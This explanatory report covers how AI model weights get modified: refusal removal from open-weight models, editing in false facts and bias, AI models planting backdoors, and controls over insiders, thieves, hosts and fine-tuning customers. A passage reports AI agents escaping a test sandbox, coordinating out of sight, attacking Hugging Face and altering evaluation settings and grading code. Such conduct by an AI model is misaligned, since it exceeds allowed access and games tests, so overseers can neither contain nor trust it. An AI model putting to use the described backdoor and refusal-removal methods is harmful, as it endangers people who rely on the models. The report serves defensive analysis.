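In a separate session, GLM-5.3 worked for a day on a private copy of a popular browser, with less than an hour of attention from an Anthropic researcher. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention. This would have cost $20.40 at Zhipu's prices.

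Anthropic also cut GLM-5.3's refusal rate on clearly harmful requests from more than 90% to between 2% and 12%, with no loss of accuracy on science questions. The work took about 2,200 GPU-hours, or roughly $4,400. Anthropic estimates that an experienced team would need about 600 GPU-hours, or $1,200. Stokel-Walker describes a modified GLM-5.3 on Hugging Face whose uploader claims a refusal rate of 7.5%, which is within Anthropic's range.

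### Does refusal removal lead to more harm?

Many people conclude from results like these that removing a model's refusals makes serious attacks more likely. They assume that the model can do the harmful work, that its refusals were preventing this, that removing them is cheap, and that doing so helps people who couldn't have done the work themselves. If any of these assumptions is false, removing the refusals adds little harm.

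The evidence of capability is strongest for computer attacks, though open-weight models are still somewhat behind. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far but placed it about four months behind the best American models. On one set of exploit tasks it scored 9.4%, while the best American score was 44.4%. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) implies a similar gap for the earlier model, released in June 2026 with cyber capabilities like those of a closed model from February. The gap seems to be closing. The UK's AI Security Institute measured it at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts it at 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

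A success rate of 50 in 410, or 12%, may sound low, but an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be

1 − (1 − 0.12)¹⁰ ≈ 0.72

The real figure is probably lower, because some flaws are much easier to exploit than others and a model may fail on the same ones every time. But an attacker needs only one working exploit to break into a computer. Neither the exploit tests nor the browser sessions are informative about other kinds of harm, such as help with biological weapons.

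GLM-5.3's refusals may not have prevented much. Fasano and colleagues tried three simple ways around them, 50 times each in a simulated setting. The two that leave the weights unchanged worked in 64% and 92% of attempts, while changing the weights to remove refusals worked every time. Someone who knows the method that worked 92% of the time therefore gains only eight percentage points by removing refusals. Someone who just types a request gains far more, because the share of harmful requests that the model answers rises from under 10% to about 90% or more. These figures come from different tests, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that removing refusals matters most to people who don't know the other methods and to people who want to run an agent for hours without a refusal interrupting it.

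None of these methods worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The comparison is a little unfair to Zhipu, because two of the three methods are impossible when the developer keeps the weights and controls what users may send. But it shows that refusals and the controls around them can prevent a lot in a closed model, so people have something to gain from an open-weight model without refusals.

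Removal is cheap by the standards of organised crime, and downloading a modified model is free. Running GLM-5.3, whose weights fill 141 files, requires data-centre hardware that few individuals own, but as Vonk points out, anyone can rent it. Until recently, only vetted defenders could get capabilities of this kind. Now the obstacle is the cost of renting hardware, and the start-up's customers don't need to rent any.

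Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts the common objection to restrictions that determined criminals could remove the refusals themselves, but he told Stokel-Walker that distributing models with the refusals already removed to everyone is a different matter. Woodward is right, because the objection applies only to criminals with the skill and patience to do the work. If the modified models disappeared, skilled groups would have to spend a few thousand dollars and some days making their own, while less skilled people would lose access until somebody shared another copy. How much that would help depends on how many serious attacks come from the less skilled group, which nobody in this debate has measured.

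None of the tests involved a beginner either. Anthropic's own researchers ran the browser sessions. They knew which target to choose and could recognise a working exploit, and an expert may achieve more in an hour than a novice does in a week. Even so, Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that although no single task holds back most cybercrime, a private AI agent that helps with many tasks could transform it, for example by letting one criminal manage a team of hacking agents. Such an agent also runs on the criminal's own machines, where no provider can notice the attack and close the account.

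Refusal removal also has legitimate uses. Security staff write exploits to find out whether their own systems are vulnerable, and a model can't easily distinguish their requests from a criminal's. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software that removes refusals, told Stokel-Walker that removal only "turns a model into an answering machine". Fasano and colleagues agree that GLM-5.3's capabilities can also help defenders. *When guardrails go wrong* cites an accidental attack on Hugging Face by AI agents as an example of how open models make defence easier.

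These points show that a ban would have drawbacks, but they don't show that the models' benefits outweigh their harm. Defenders can often get strong models in other ways that attackers can't, such as the access schemes that Anthropic and Zhipu ran for vetted partners, but most small companies will never be in such a scheme. Some models are also hard to call neutral because of how their uploaders describe them. Stokel-Walker found one version of GLM-5.3 whose makers call it "built for offensive cybersecurity" and claim to have tested it on writing ransomware. Hugging Face had removed another version with a similar label in October, under rules that it seems to apply unevenly.

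There is little sign so far of the predicted attacks. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports Nathan Lambert's view that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its weights became public. Lambert, who writes about open models, thinks this weakens the case for banning them. It does weaken predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time, and victims rarely learn which software an attacker used, especially if the attacker ran it privately.

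Many participants in this debate have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Vonk notes that GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China* (Wright, 2026) argues that fears about open-weight models are at least as much about winning the AI race as about safety. George Kurtz, who told Stokel-Walker that models without refusals are "certainly problematic", runs the security company CrowdStrike. The start-up that sells such a model has the opposite interest. These interests don't make Anthropic's measurements wrong, and CAISI also rates GLM-5.3 highly, though well below the best American models, but they are a reason to trust the measurements more than the policies people base on them.

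On balance, refusal removal probably increases the risk of computer attacks, mainly by helping people who know enough to direct an attack but not enough to write the exploits. It saves experts some time. The argument is much weaker for the smaller models that probably make up most of the 6,500, because their refusals were not blocking access to much capability. Arditi, whose research made the method possible, told Stokel-Walker of feeling "a bit torn" about it.

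If people will keep removing refusals from models, defenders may do better to prepare for attackers who have these models than to try to keep the models from them, and Saxe argues against focusing on access. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) sees the same assumption in a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. Uren thinks the agencies no longer believe offensive AI can be limited to people with good intentions.

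### Planting false facts and bias

The debate about refusals concerns changes that everyone knows about, whereas hidden changes work only if users don't suspect them. A company might download an open-weight model and build a service on it without knowing that somebody has edited a few facts in the model. Its customers would then get the altered answers from a source they have reason to trust.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, studied this as a new kind of attack, which uses methods for editing facts to put harmful content into a model. They found that an attacker can insert falsehoods about both common knowledge and obscure matters, and that this works particularly well for common knowledge. This is a little surprising, because a model's original training data presumably contains far more text that contradicts those falsehoods.

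They also inserted biased sentences about groups of people. A single sentence reduced the model's fairness overall, not just on the subject of that sentence, much as Microsoft's single prompt had a broad effect. Edited facts usually have narrower effects, and often fail to change even the answers that follow from them. This may be because a biased sentence strengthens a tendency the model already has, while a false fact conflicts with everything else the model has learned about the subject. If so, someone who wants to do wide damage only needs to strengthen a tendency the model already has.

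Chen and colleagues report that these edits are very hard to notice, which is plausible for single facts, given how little ROME disturbed related ones. Such attacks may work less well in practice, since many edits fail when the model answers freely. But this is less of a problem for an attacker than for a company that wants to correct a particular error, because the attacker can try many falsehoods and publish the model once some of them work.

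Anyone who asks the right question will see an inserted falsehood. An attacker can avoid this with a backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally until the input contains a chosen trigger that only the attacker needs to know.

### Backdoors written by AI models

People have planted backdoors for years by tampering with training data or using specialised editing methods, which take some expertise. AI models can now edit weights from a plain-language description, and in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) tested whether they could plant backdoors this way. They gave five AI models the weights of a small network and told them what the trigger was and what it should do. The models had no examples from the task, could not run the network or compute gradients, and got no feedback, because testing began only after they had finished.

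The attack targeted three networks. The first recognises handwritten digits and has about 235,000 weights. The second sorts photographs into ten classes and has about 11 million weights. The third is the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 494 million weights and had to sort news articles into four topics. In each case, the trigger was meant to make the network choose a class the attacker had picked.

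The main measure is the attack success rate:

attack success = (triggered inputs put in the attacker's class) / (all triggered inputs)

The attack success rate should include only inputs that belong to another class, since otherwise a correct answer could look like a successful attack. A high rate alone doesn't prove there is a backdoor, because a network that always chose the attacker's class would score 100%. The edited network must also remain accurate on ordinary inputs.

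| Editor | Digits: attack success | Photographs: attack success | Photographs: ordinary accuracy | News: attack success | News: ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.6% | 1.3% | 92.0% | 0.9% | 94.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 90.5% | 100% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 83.5% | 0.9% | 94.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 100% | 100% | 85.8% | 0.9% | 80.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100% | 100% | 69.5% | 3.5% | 75.5% |
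| Tencent Hy4 | 100% | 1.3% | 91.6% | 1.0% | 94.8% |
| training on tampered data | 99.8% | 94.6% | 90.7% | 100% | 94.0% |

All five editors put a working backdoor in the digit network, with no measurable loss of accuracy. Four succeeded with the photograph network. Only Astra succeeded with both of these and the language model, and its edits did at least as well as training on tampered data, the older method in the last row. Astra changed six weights in the digit network, 83,407 in the photograph network and 119,300 in the language model, or 0.02% of the language model's weights. Training on tampered data changed more than 90% of the weights in every case.

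Some of the successful edits would be easy to notice. The photograph network that DeepSeek edited lost more than 22 percentage points of accuracy and put 24.4% of ordinary pictures from other classes in the attacker's class. Astra's edit to the language model lowered its accuracy by only 0.29 points, or 22 extra mistakes on the 7,600 test articles. Accuracy would vary by about as much from one sample of that size to another, so a buyer who checked only accuracy would see nothing wrong.

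Astra could do this without any data, although most of its failures in Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani's benchmark came from not having real data. The difference is probably that the attacker decides what the trigger looks like and what should follow it. The editor only has to connect a known input to a known output and disturb the rest as little as possible. It doesn't need to find out what the right answer is, as it must when it repairs a fault or adapts a network to new photographs. This would also help to explain why Astra could plant a backdoor in a language model without running it, while the agents in WeightBench mostly failed to repair language models under similar restrictions. However, WeightBench didn't include Astra, so the difference may be due to the editor and not the task.

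### From small classifiers to deployed systems

Wang and colleagues show that an attacker with write access and a good enough editor no longer needs training data, training software or knowledge of how to edit weights to create a backdoor. They don't show how often a request succeeds, because they report one finished network per editor and task without a complete record of attempts. Astra's three successes therefore don't establish a 100% success rate. They also tested only one trigger for each network.

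The larger gap is between choosing a label and doing the work of a modern assistant. Even the language model in this study only had to pick one of four topics, in a fixed format. A deployed assistant writes long answers that depend on earlier parts of the conversation, and it may use other software. A useful backdoor there would have to respond to its trigger in many contexts and then produce something complicated, such as a harmful program that looks harmless. Nobody in this study tried to write such a backdoor into a model with hundreds of billions of weights, so the results are only weak evidence about whether today's editors could.

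Other research makes the possibility harder to dismiss. Wang and colleagues cite work from November 2026 by Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft Research, who altered a small number of inactive neurons so that AI agents take malicious actions when a trigger appears. They used a specialised procedure that relies on the target model's internal signals, rather than asking an AI model for a backdoor, though a coding agent did help to discover the central idea. The edits that Sutton and colleagues made to models with up to 8 billion weights suggest that selectivity isn't an obstacle in larger language models either.

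Users can't count on later fine-tuning to remove a backdoor. Fine-tuning often erases edited facts, but Kurita and colleagues showed in 2020 that backdoors in language models can survive it. An attacker can also fine-tune a copy in advance, as a typical user would, and check whether the backdoor still works.

None of these studies documents a planted falsehood or a backdoor in the weights harming anyone outside a test. This is only mildly reassuring, because a backdoor does nothing until someone uses the trigger, and the victim may then mistake the result for an ordinary error. Attackers have already used model-sharing sites to deliver another kind of attack. OODA Loop's *Hackers have uploaded thousands of malicious files to Hugging Face repository* describes fake accounts in the names of companies such as Facebook and Visa. Someone falsely presented one model as coming from the genetic-testing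 company 23andMe, and people downloaded it thousands of times before anyone noticed that it contained code for stealing passwords.

The harm in that case came from ordinary malicious code packaged with the model, not from its weights. Hugging Face now scans uploads for such code. A similar fake account could distribute weights with a backdoor, and a scan for malicious code would not find it, because the weights file contains only numbers and the backdoor just changes a few of them.

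## Who can write to a model, and the controls on each

What someone can achieve by modifying a model depends on whose copy of the weights they can write to. They can remove refusals in their own copy, but a backdoor is useful only in a copy that other people run. Companies know a good deal about guarding files on their own computers but can do much less about copies that other people already hold.

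### The developer's staff

Employees of an AI company change weights as part of their job. They run the training, merge add-ons and put the finished file on the servers that run the model for the public. Anyone who can replace that file can change the model for every user at once. Such an employee already has the computing power and skill to make an unauthorized change, and may even have the original training data.

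Security teams limit this power with controls that are much older than AI. Under least privilege, each account has only the permissions that its owner's job requires, so an engineer who tests a model can run it but can't overwrite its weights. With two-person approval, the software rejects a change until a second authorised employee has agreed to it. Suppose that 100 employees can each replace the weights, and that each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being malicious, bribed or blackmailed. The chance that the group includes at least one such person is

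1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

If the company cuts the group to 10, the chance falls to about 1%. If every change also requires two people, an attacker needs two such employees among the 10, and the chance falls to about 1 in 22,000. These numbers are invented, and the last one assumes that approvers read what they approve, since a colleague who approves everything adds no protection.

Logging records who opened or changed the weights, and when. It doesn't prevent changes, but it lets the company find them and restore the old file, as long as whoever made them can't also edit the log.

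A review process can fail even for something much simpler than weights, such as a prompt. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok gave answers that included theories about "white genocide" in South Africa. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk’s xAI tries to explain Grok’s South African race relations freakout* quotes a company statement that someone had changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI said the change had circumvented its code review for prompts and that the company had reversed it.

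Running the weights with an empty prompt would have shown no change, so by that test nobody had modified the model. The change was in the operator's prompt, and deleting a few sentences restored the system. Users could not have told the difference, though, and the control that failed, which should also protect weights, had failed before. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) recalls that in February an xAI co-founder blamed an employee for an unapproved prompt change, which had made Grok briefly censor sources about misinformation spread by Musk and Donald Trump. Two such changes in about three months suggest that employees were expected to follow the review process but that the software didn't force them to.

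xAI promised additional checks on employees and a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. It also began to publish Grok's prompts, so that anyone can read each change. That remedy doesn't carry over to weights, because a list of altered numbers would mean nothing to most readers. The explanation also comes from xAI itself, which had an interest in blaming an unauthorised change.

### Thieves

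Someone who steals the weights of a closed model can modify their copy as freely as someone who downloads an open-weight model. They can remove its refusals or train it further without affecting the developer's copy. The developer can restrict these changes only through controls put in place before the theft.

The usual framework for preventing such thefts comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND. It covers 38 distinct attack methods, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a company that one of the co-authors runs. Many involve no hacking. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo mentions bribery, extortion, getting an accomplice hired, suppliers with access to information, and armed break-ins.

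The report defines five security levels by the attackers that each should stop:

- SL1 stops amateurs.
- SL2 stops most professionals who make a moderate effort or attack many targets at once.
- SL3 stops criminal gangs and insiders.
- SL4 stops most routine operations by the leading state agencies.
- SL5 could plausibly stop the operations to which those agencies give top priority.

Even SL5, the top security level, is defined as providing only plausible protection. The industry is still working out what SL5 would require of AI data centres, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, is a first attempt to set those requirements.

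Weights are in some ways easy to guard. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) contrasts them with know-how, which is scattered over code, documents and people's heads and which an employee can give away in a short conversation. Weights are a file, which a company can keep in a few places. But researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops, according to *Security*, a talk for the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, though the speaker expects developers to increasingly confine them to data centres.

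The size of the file helps as well. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills 2 terabytes. If a company caps the data leaving its servers at 1 megabyte per second, then copying out the whole file takes

2 × 10¹² / 10⁶ = 2 million seconds

or about 23 days, during which somebody may notice. Text takes up so little room that a cap can still let the model's answers through. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it reported both limits of this kind and two-person approval for access to weights.

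Limits on outgoing data don't prevent tampering, because an edit is incoming data and can be tiny. The repair that stopped Qwen from looping changed 131,072 weights, or about 262 kilobytes at two bytes each, which is less than most photographs. A company can therefore be well protected against theft and still be open to sabotage. RAND's levels measure protection against theft, so a customer who hears that a developer has reached SL3 should still ask who can overwrite the weights.

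Developers' public reports in 2026 have focused on what their own models might do. OpenAI announced in November that it trains models without live internet access and surrounds them with network barriers, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. These barriers also make it harder for a human thief to send data out, though OpenAI did not claim that they were impossible to breach.

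### The developer as a remote supplier

A developer may also supply a model that runs on somebody else's systems. The developer made the weights and will make the next version, but it may have no connection to the copy in use. In 2026, courts considered how much power this arrangement leaves a developer, after a dispute between the US Department of War (the Pentagon) and Anthropic.

The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security work, in March 2025 under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused on 26 February 2026. On 3 March, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth formally designated the company's technology a supply chain risk, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts. Hegseth relied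 on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

The Pentagon's argument about access came from a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, that the model could "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data, and that it might contain hidden biases or backdoors. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the record to explain how Anthropic could do any of this to a model in use (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

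According to evidence that Anthropic submitted and the government did not rebut, Claude doesn't change by itself once deployed, and Anthropic can't access it, alter it or shut it down. Anthropic also can't see the Pentagon's prompts. Its contract bans certain uses, but it has no technical means of enforcing the ban. To change how Claude behaves for the Pentagon, Anthropic has to train a new model and offer it as a replacement. The Pentagon and the cloud providers then test that model on realistic prompts before the Pentagon approves it, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises the tests.

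By the end of the case, the government had backed away from its claim of backdoor access. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model and argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic. On 27 August, Lin ruled for the company on nearly all its claims.

A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the other law, with two of three judges upholding the exclusion. That law covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. Anthropic argued that Congress meant the law for hostile states and other saboteurs. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a trade group that backed Anthropic in court, explains that the majority gave both words neutral meanings, roughly "control skilfully" and "decline to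 allow". On that reading, the Pentagon didn't have to show bad intent.

The majority pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing work for government users. In 2025, for example, the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, though according to the California order, Anthropic worked promptly to resolve the problem. There had also been a dispute about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Anthropic replied that it has no remote "kill switch". According to Bot Mutiny, the judges answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't rely on AI systems that stay "trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the law as aimed at deceptive sabotage, not at a supplier that openly enforces its terms.

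The two rulings are compatible on the technical question. The appeals court's point about new versions holds even if Anthropic can't change the copy the Pentagon already has. It is also a good point, because a supplier decides what the next model will refuse to do, and tests before deployment can miss a behaviour that appears only on a rare input. But every company that trains a closed model for the Pentagon has this influence, so it isn't a reason to exclude one supplier and keep the others. The case for excluding Anthropic in particular has to rest on its restrictions and the dispute over them.

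A customer's practical controls are to keep its own copy of the weights, test each new version before accepting it and have a second supplier ready. A customer can also stop buying. At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government could have done this without declaring the company a risk (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

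### Customers of fine-tuning services

A fine-tuning service lets customers change a model without holding its weights. The customer supplies examples or rewards, and the provider runs the training on its own computers. For a closed model, this is normally the only write access an outsider can get, so the provider's checks determine who can modify it. With an open-weight model, the customer could download the weights instead, and the service mainly saves them hardware and effort.

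Tinker, a fine-tuning service from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, mostly offers open-weight models. It started in October 2025 with 14 models and has since added more than 20, with between 4 billion and 1 trillion weights, according to the company's *One Year of Tinker* (2026). Customers write their own training program, which calls Tinker to generate text, compute gradients, update the weights and save the result. They choose the loss and the rewards, so they can use nearly any fine-tuning method. The company also publishes recipes for common kinds of training, with documentation for coding agents as well as people. Someone with modest skills and no GPUs can therefore retrain a model whose retraining would otherwise need a data centre.

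Thinking Machines Lab lists security features such as single sign-on, role-based permissions, and a log that administrators can inspect. These features apply least privilege within the customer's organisation and stop unauthorised employees from retraining its model, but they don't restrict what the customer itself trains a model to do.

A provider can restrict its customers with four main checks. The simplest is to verify their identity, which discourages people who don't want their name attached to a harmful model and makes it harder for a banned customer to open another account. It doesn't stop a criminal with a stolen identity, or an honest business that removes its model's refusals by accident.

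Screening uploaded data costs the provider little and happens before any harm is done. When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in August 2023, it said it would screen customers' training data with its moderation software and a system based on GPT-4. However, in work for the UK AI Security Institute, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) found that screening individual examples is not enough to prevent misuse (*Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs*). Even fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model stop refusing harmful requests, as happened with the models that Wu and colleagues tried to repair.

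Testing the finished model avoids this weakness because the result doesn't depend on how the refusals disappeared. The provider sends the model a set of harmful requests and withholds the model if it answers too many. Such a test won't find a backdoor unless the requests include the trigger. A service like Tinker also has no obvious point at which the model is finished, because the customer's program can generate text from a half-trained model at any time. The provider would have to test every saved version or accept some use before the test.

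While the model is in use, the provider's monitoring software looks for harmful requests and answers that the tests missed, and the provider can close the account. But monitoring detects harmful behaviour only after it has appeared, and business customers may object to having their conversations inspected. It also works only while the model stays on the provider's servers. A customer who can download a finished LoRA add-on, and who already has the open-weight model it belongs to, can run the two together without being monitored.

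Testing and monitoring together are probably the best protection for a closed model, with identity checks to keep banned customers from returning. All four checks matter less for open-weight models, because a customer who fails them can rent GPUs and train the model elsewhere. The checks still raise the cost and skill required, which would deter some people.

### Cloud hosts

A cloud host that runs models for other companies has to load the weights onto its machines, so its administrators could alter a model. They have plenty of computing power and usually the skill. They may also have legitimate reasons to change the weights. For instance, many hosts round them to fewer digits so that a model takes up less memory, which slightly changes its answers.

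A host could change a model's behavior without editing its main file by attaching a LoRA adapter that the customer never asked for. It might apply the adapter only to that customer's requests.

Contracts are the main control on a host, and reputation helps, since a host caught tampering with models would lose its business. Confidential computing is a technical control in which special processors keep the weights encrypted in memory and give the model's owner cryptographic evidence of which software is running. If the hardware works as intended, an administrator can neither read the weights nor replace the software unnoticed. This protects against the host's staff, but not against a fault in the processor or an instruction that the owner approved by mistake.

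### Redistributors and downloaders

A redistributor downloads a model, changes it and uploads the result for others. They have complete control of the weights but lack users, because people have no particular reason to trust a stranger's version. This is why the attackers on Hugging Face posed as well-known companies. A redistributor can also pass on a harmful change unknowingly, for example by converting an edited model into a format that runs on home computers.

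The site can confirm which accounts belong to a company, scan files for malicious code and delete models that break its rules. Developers can also sign their files so that users can recognise an altered copy. Deleting a model makes it harder to find but doesn't affect anyone who already has it, and another account can upload the same file again.

People who download a model for their own use face no access control. They can change anything in their copy, as often as they like, and nobody else sees the changes. Skill and hardware limit them. A single GPU is enough for many small models, but not for GLM-5.3.

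### AI agents with access to computers

An AI agent can change anything its account has permission to change. Many agents have write access for good reasons, as Astra did when it edited Qwen, and companies that use agents for AI research may let them start training runs. It is harder to tell whether an agent could get write access that nobody meant to give it.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated for a cybersecurity test escaped and broke into Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #195* (2026), five of the agents also ran commands on the company's own research computers on 19 July, changed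 evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

Nobody has reported that the agents changed any model's weights. Evaluation settings determine how a test runs, and changing them does not directly change the model. The incident is still relevant because someone who can run commands on a research computer could overwrite a weights file if their account had permission to do so. It is unclear whether the agents' accounts had that permission. Settings can also affect weights indirectly. If a developer uses test scores as rewards in training, changing the scoring changes what the next round of training reinforces. There is no evidence that this happened in July.

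OpenAI has since added controls that resemble those for human staff. EconoTimes reports that the company monitors all activity by its most capable research models, and that if one reaches the internet, the system automatically alerts security staff and pauses the work. OpenAI also has teams of its own models try to break out of the isolated environments. The monitors have detected at least one failure, in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

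The company can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. That is fast enough to interrupt a training run or a long search for the right edit, such as Astra's eight-hour search on Qwen. It is too slow to stop an agent that already has its edit, because a computer can write a few hundred kilobytes in a fraction of a second. Permissions have to prevent that kind of edit. An agent that only needs to run a model should have an account that can't write to the weights, and a person should approve any change an agent proposes. A second agent is a weaker approver, especially if it runs on the same model, because the two may well make the same mistake or fall for the same trick.

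### What publication changes

These are the eight parties, with the four requirements for changing a model and the control that matters most for each:

| Party | Access | Data | Computing | Skill | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff | the public's copy, if permitted | own examples, sometimes the original data | ample | high | least privilege, second approver, logs |
| Developer as supplier | new versions only | ample | ample | high | customer's tests before accepting a version |
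| Thief | a stolen copy | must find or write examples | must own or rent | varies | security before the theft |
| Fine-tuning customer | through the provider | must find or write examples | the provider's | modest | tests of the model, monitoring |
| Cloud host | the copies it runs | must find or write examples | ample | usually high | contracts, confidential computing |
| Redistributor | own copy | must find or write examples | one GPU for many small models | varies | the sharing site's rules, signatures |
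| Downloader | own copy | must find or write examples | one GPU for many small models | modest with an AI editor | none on access |
| AI agent | whatever its account allows | can often write its own | whatever its user provides | high for the best models | permissions, isolation, monitoring |

The data column shows little difference between the parties, because having the original training data gives the developer little advantage. The parties differ much more in their access to the model, which is why developers of closed models put so much effort into controlling access.

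Access controls rely on someone who can prevent a change to the weights, such as a colleague who must approve it or a provider who can close an account. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can modify them on their own computer without approval, and the developer cannot see what they do. Zhipu could choose who had GLM-5.3 before its release, but it could not recall the file afterwards.

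A developer also can't undo publication, though it can still publish a closed model later. After publication, it controls only its official download page and whatever it releases next. It can keep altered copies from passing as its own, but to make the model itself hard to change, it has to build resistance into the weights before anyone downloads them.

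## Models built to resist modification

Tamper resistance measures how much data, computing and skill someone with a model's weights needs to undo its safeguards. Casper and colleagues state that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at most make this too much work for most people who might try.

### What a claim of resistance has to specify

A claim that a model resists tampering should state what access the modifier has, how much data and computing they can use, which behaviour the safeguard prevents, and how much usefulness the model loses. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, cover all four. Their modifier has the weights and may change any of them, but has limited computing, for example enough for 500 steps of fine-tuning. Someone with enough computing to repeat much of the original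 training could train an unprotected model instead. The safeguard holds if the model still does badly on questions about dangerous subjects after the attack. They also test the model on other subjects, because overwriting the weights with random numbers would give perfect resistance but make the model useless.

The modified model's usefulness matters too. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tuned their attacks on Qwen3-8B purely to get the most harmful answers, and full fine-tuning cut the model's accuracy on a general test from 59% to 18%. A model this damaged will answer a criminal's question but may well get the answer wrong, so the researchers counted only attacks that preserved at least 90% of the model's original score.

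A model's resistance to modification also depends heavily on whether it refuses to use an ability or never acquired it. Refusal training is easy to undo because it leaves the knowledge in place. "Unlearning" methods train a finished model to do badly on a chosen subject, but much of the knowledge evidently remains, since Casper and colleagues report that dozens of fine-tuning steps have consistently been enough to reverse the leading methods. If a model never learned the subject, the modifier has to teach it.

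### Training against simulated attacks

Ordinary safety training does not account for what happens if someone trains the model further. Two sets of weights can behave equally well before further training but lose their safeguards at very different rates once it begins. Tamirisa and colleagues' method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), searches for weights that retain their safeguards during further training.

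TAR consists of one optimisation inside another. The inner one imitates a modifier, who starts from the weights θ and takes a limited number of steps to lower the loss on harmful text. Call the resulting weights a(θ). The outer one belongs to the developer:

minimise over θ: λ₁ · (average over attacks a of L_safe(a(θ))) + λ₂ · L_keep(θ)

L_safe is low if the model is still safe after the attack. L_keep is low if the unattacked model predicts harmless text well and its internal vectors for that text stay close to their original values. λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two aims.

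The software runs a 64-step attack on the model, computes the gradient of L_safe at the attacked weights, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This approximates the exact gradient, which would require tracing how each original weight affects all 64 steps. To restrict dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues repeated the cycle 750 times.

In 2023, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues proposed "self-destructing models", designed to maximize the attacker's loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues used this objective as L_safe, the loss rose sharply in the first few steps of an attack and then fell again, so a modifier only had to continue the attack. They got better results by rewarding the attacked model for being as uncertain as possible about the next word, which eventually blocked the simulated attack at every step.

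They then attacked Llama 3 8B in 26 ways, with these average results for biosecurity. The questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%.

| | Dangerous subject, before attacks | Dangerous subject, after attacks | Other subjects, before attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
| RMU, an unlearning method | 31.2% | 64.9% | 65.8% |
| TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% | 54.7% |

Before the attacks, RMU looks nearly as safe as TAR and loses much less general knowledge. TAR's safety advantage appears only after the attacks. However, TAR causes a large drop in accuracy on other subjects, 10.6 percentage points when averaged over biology, chemistry and computer security. It was also much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, the TAR model complied with 63.9% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

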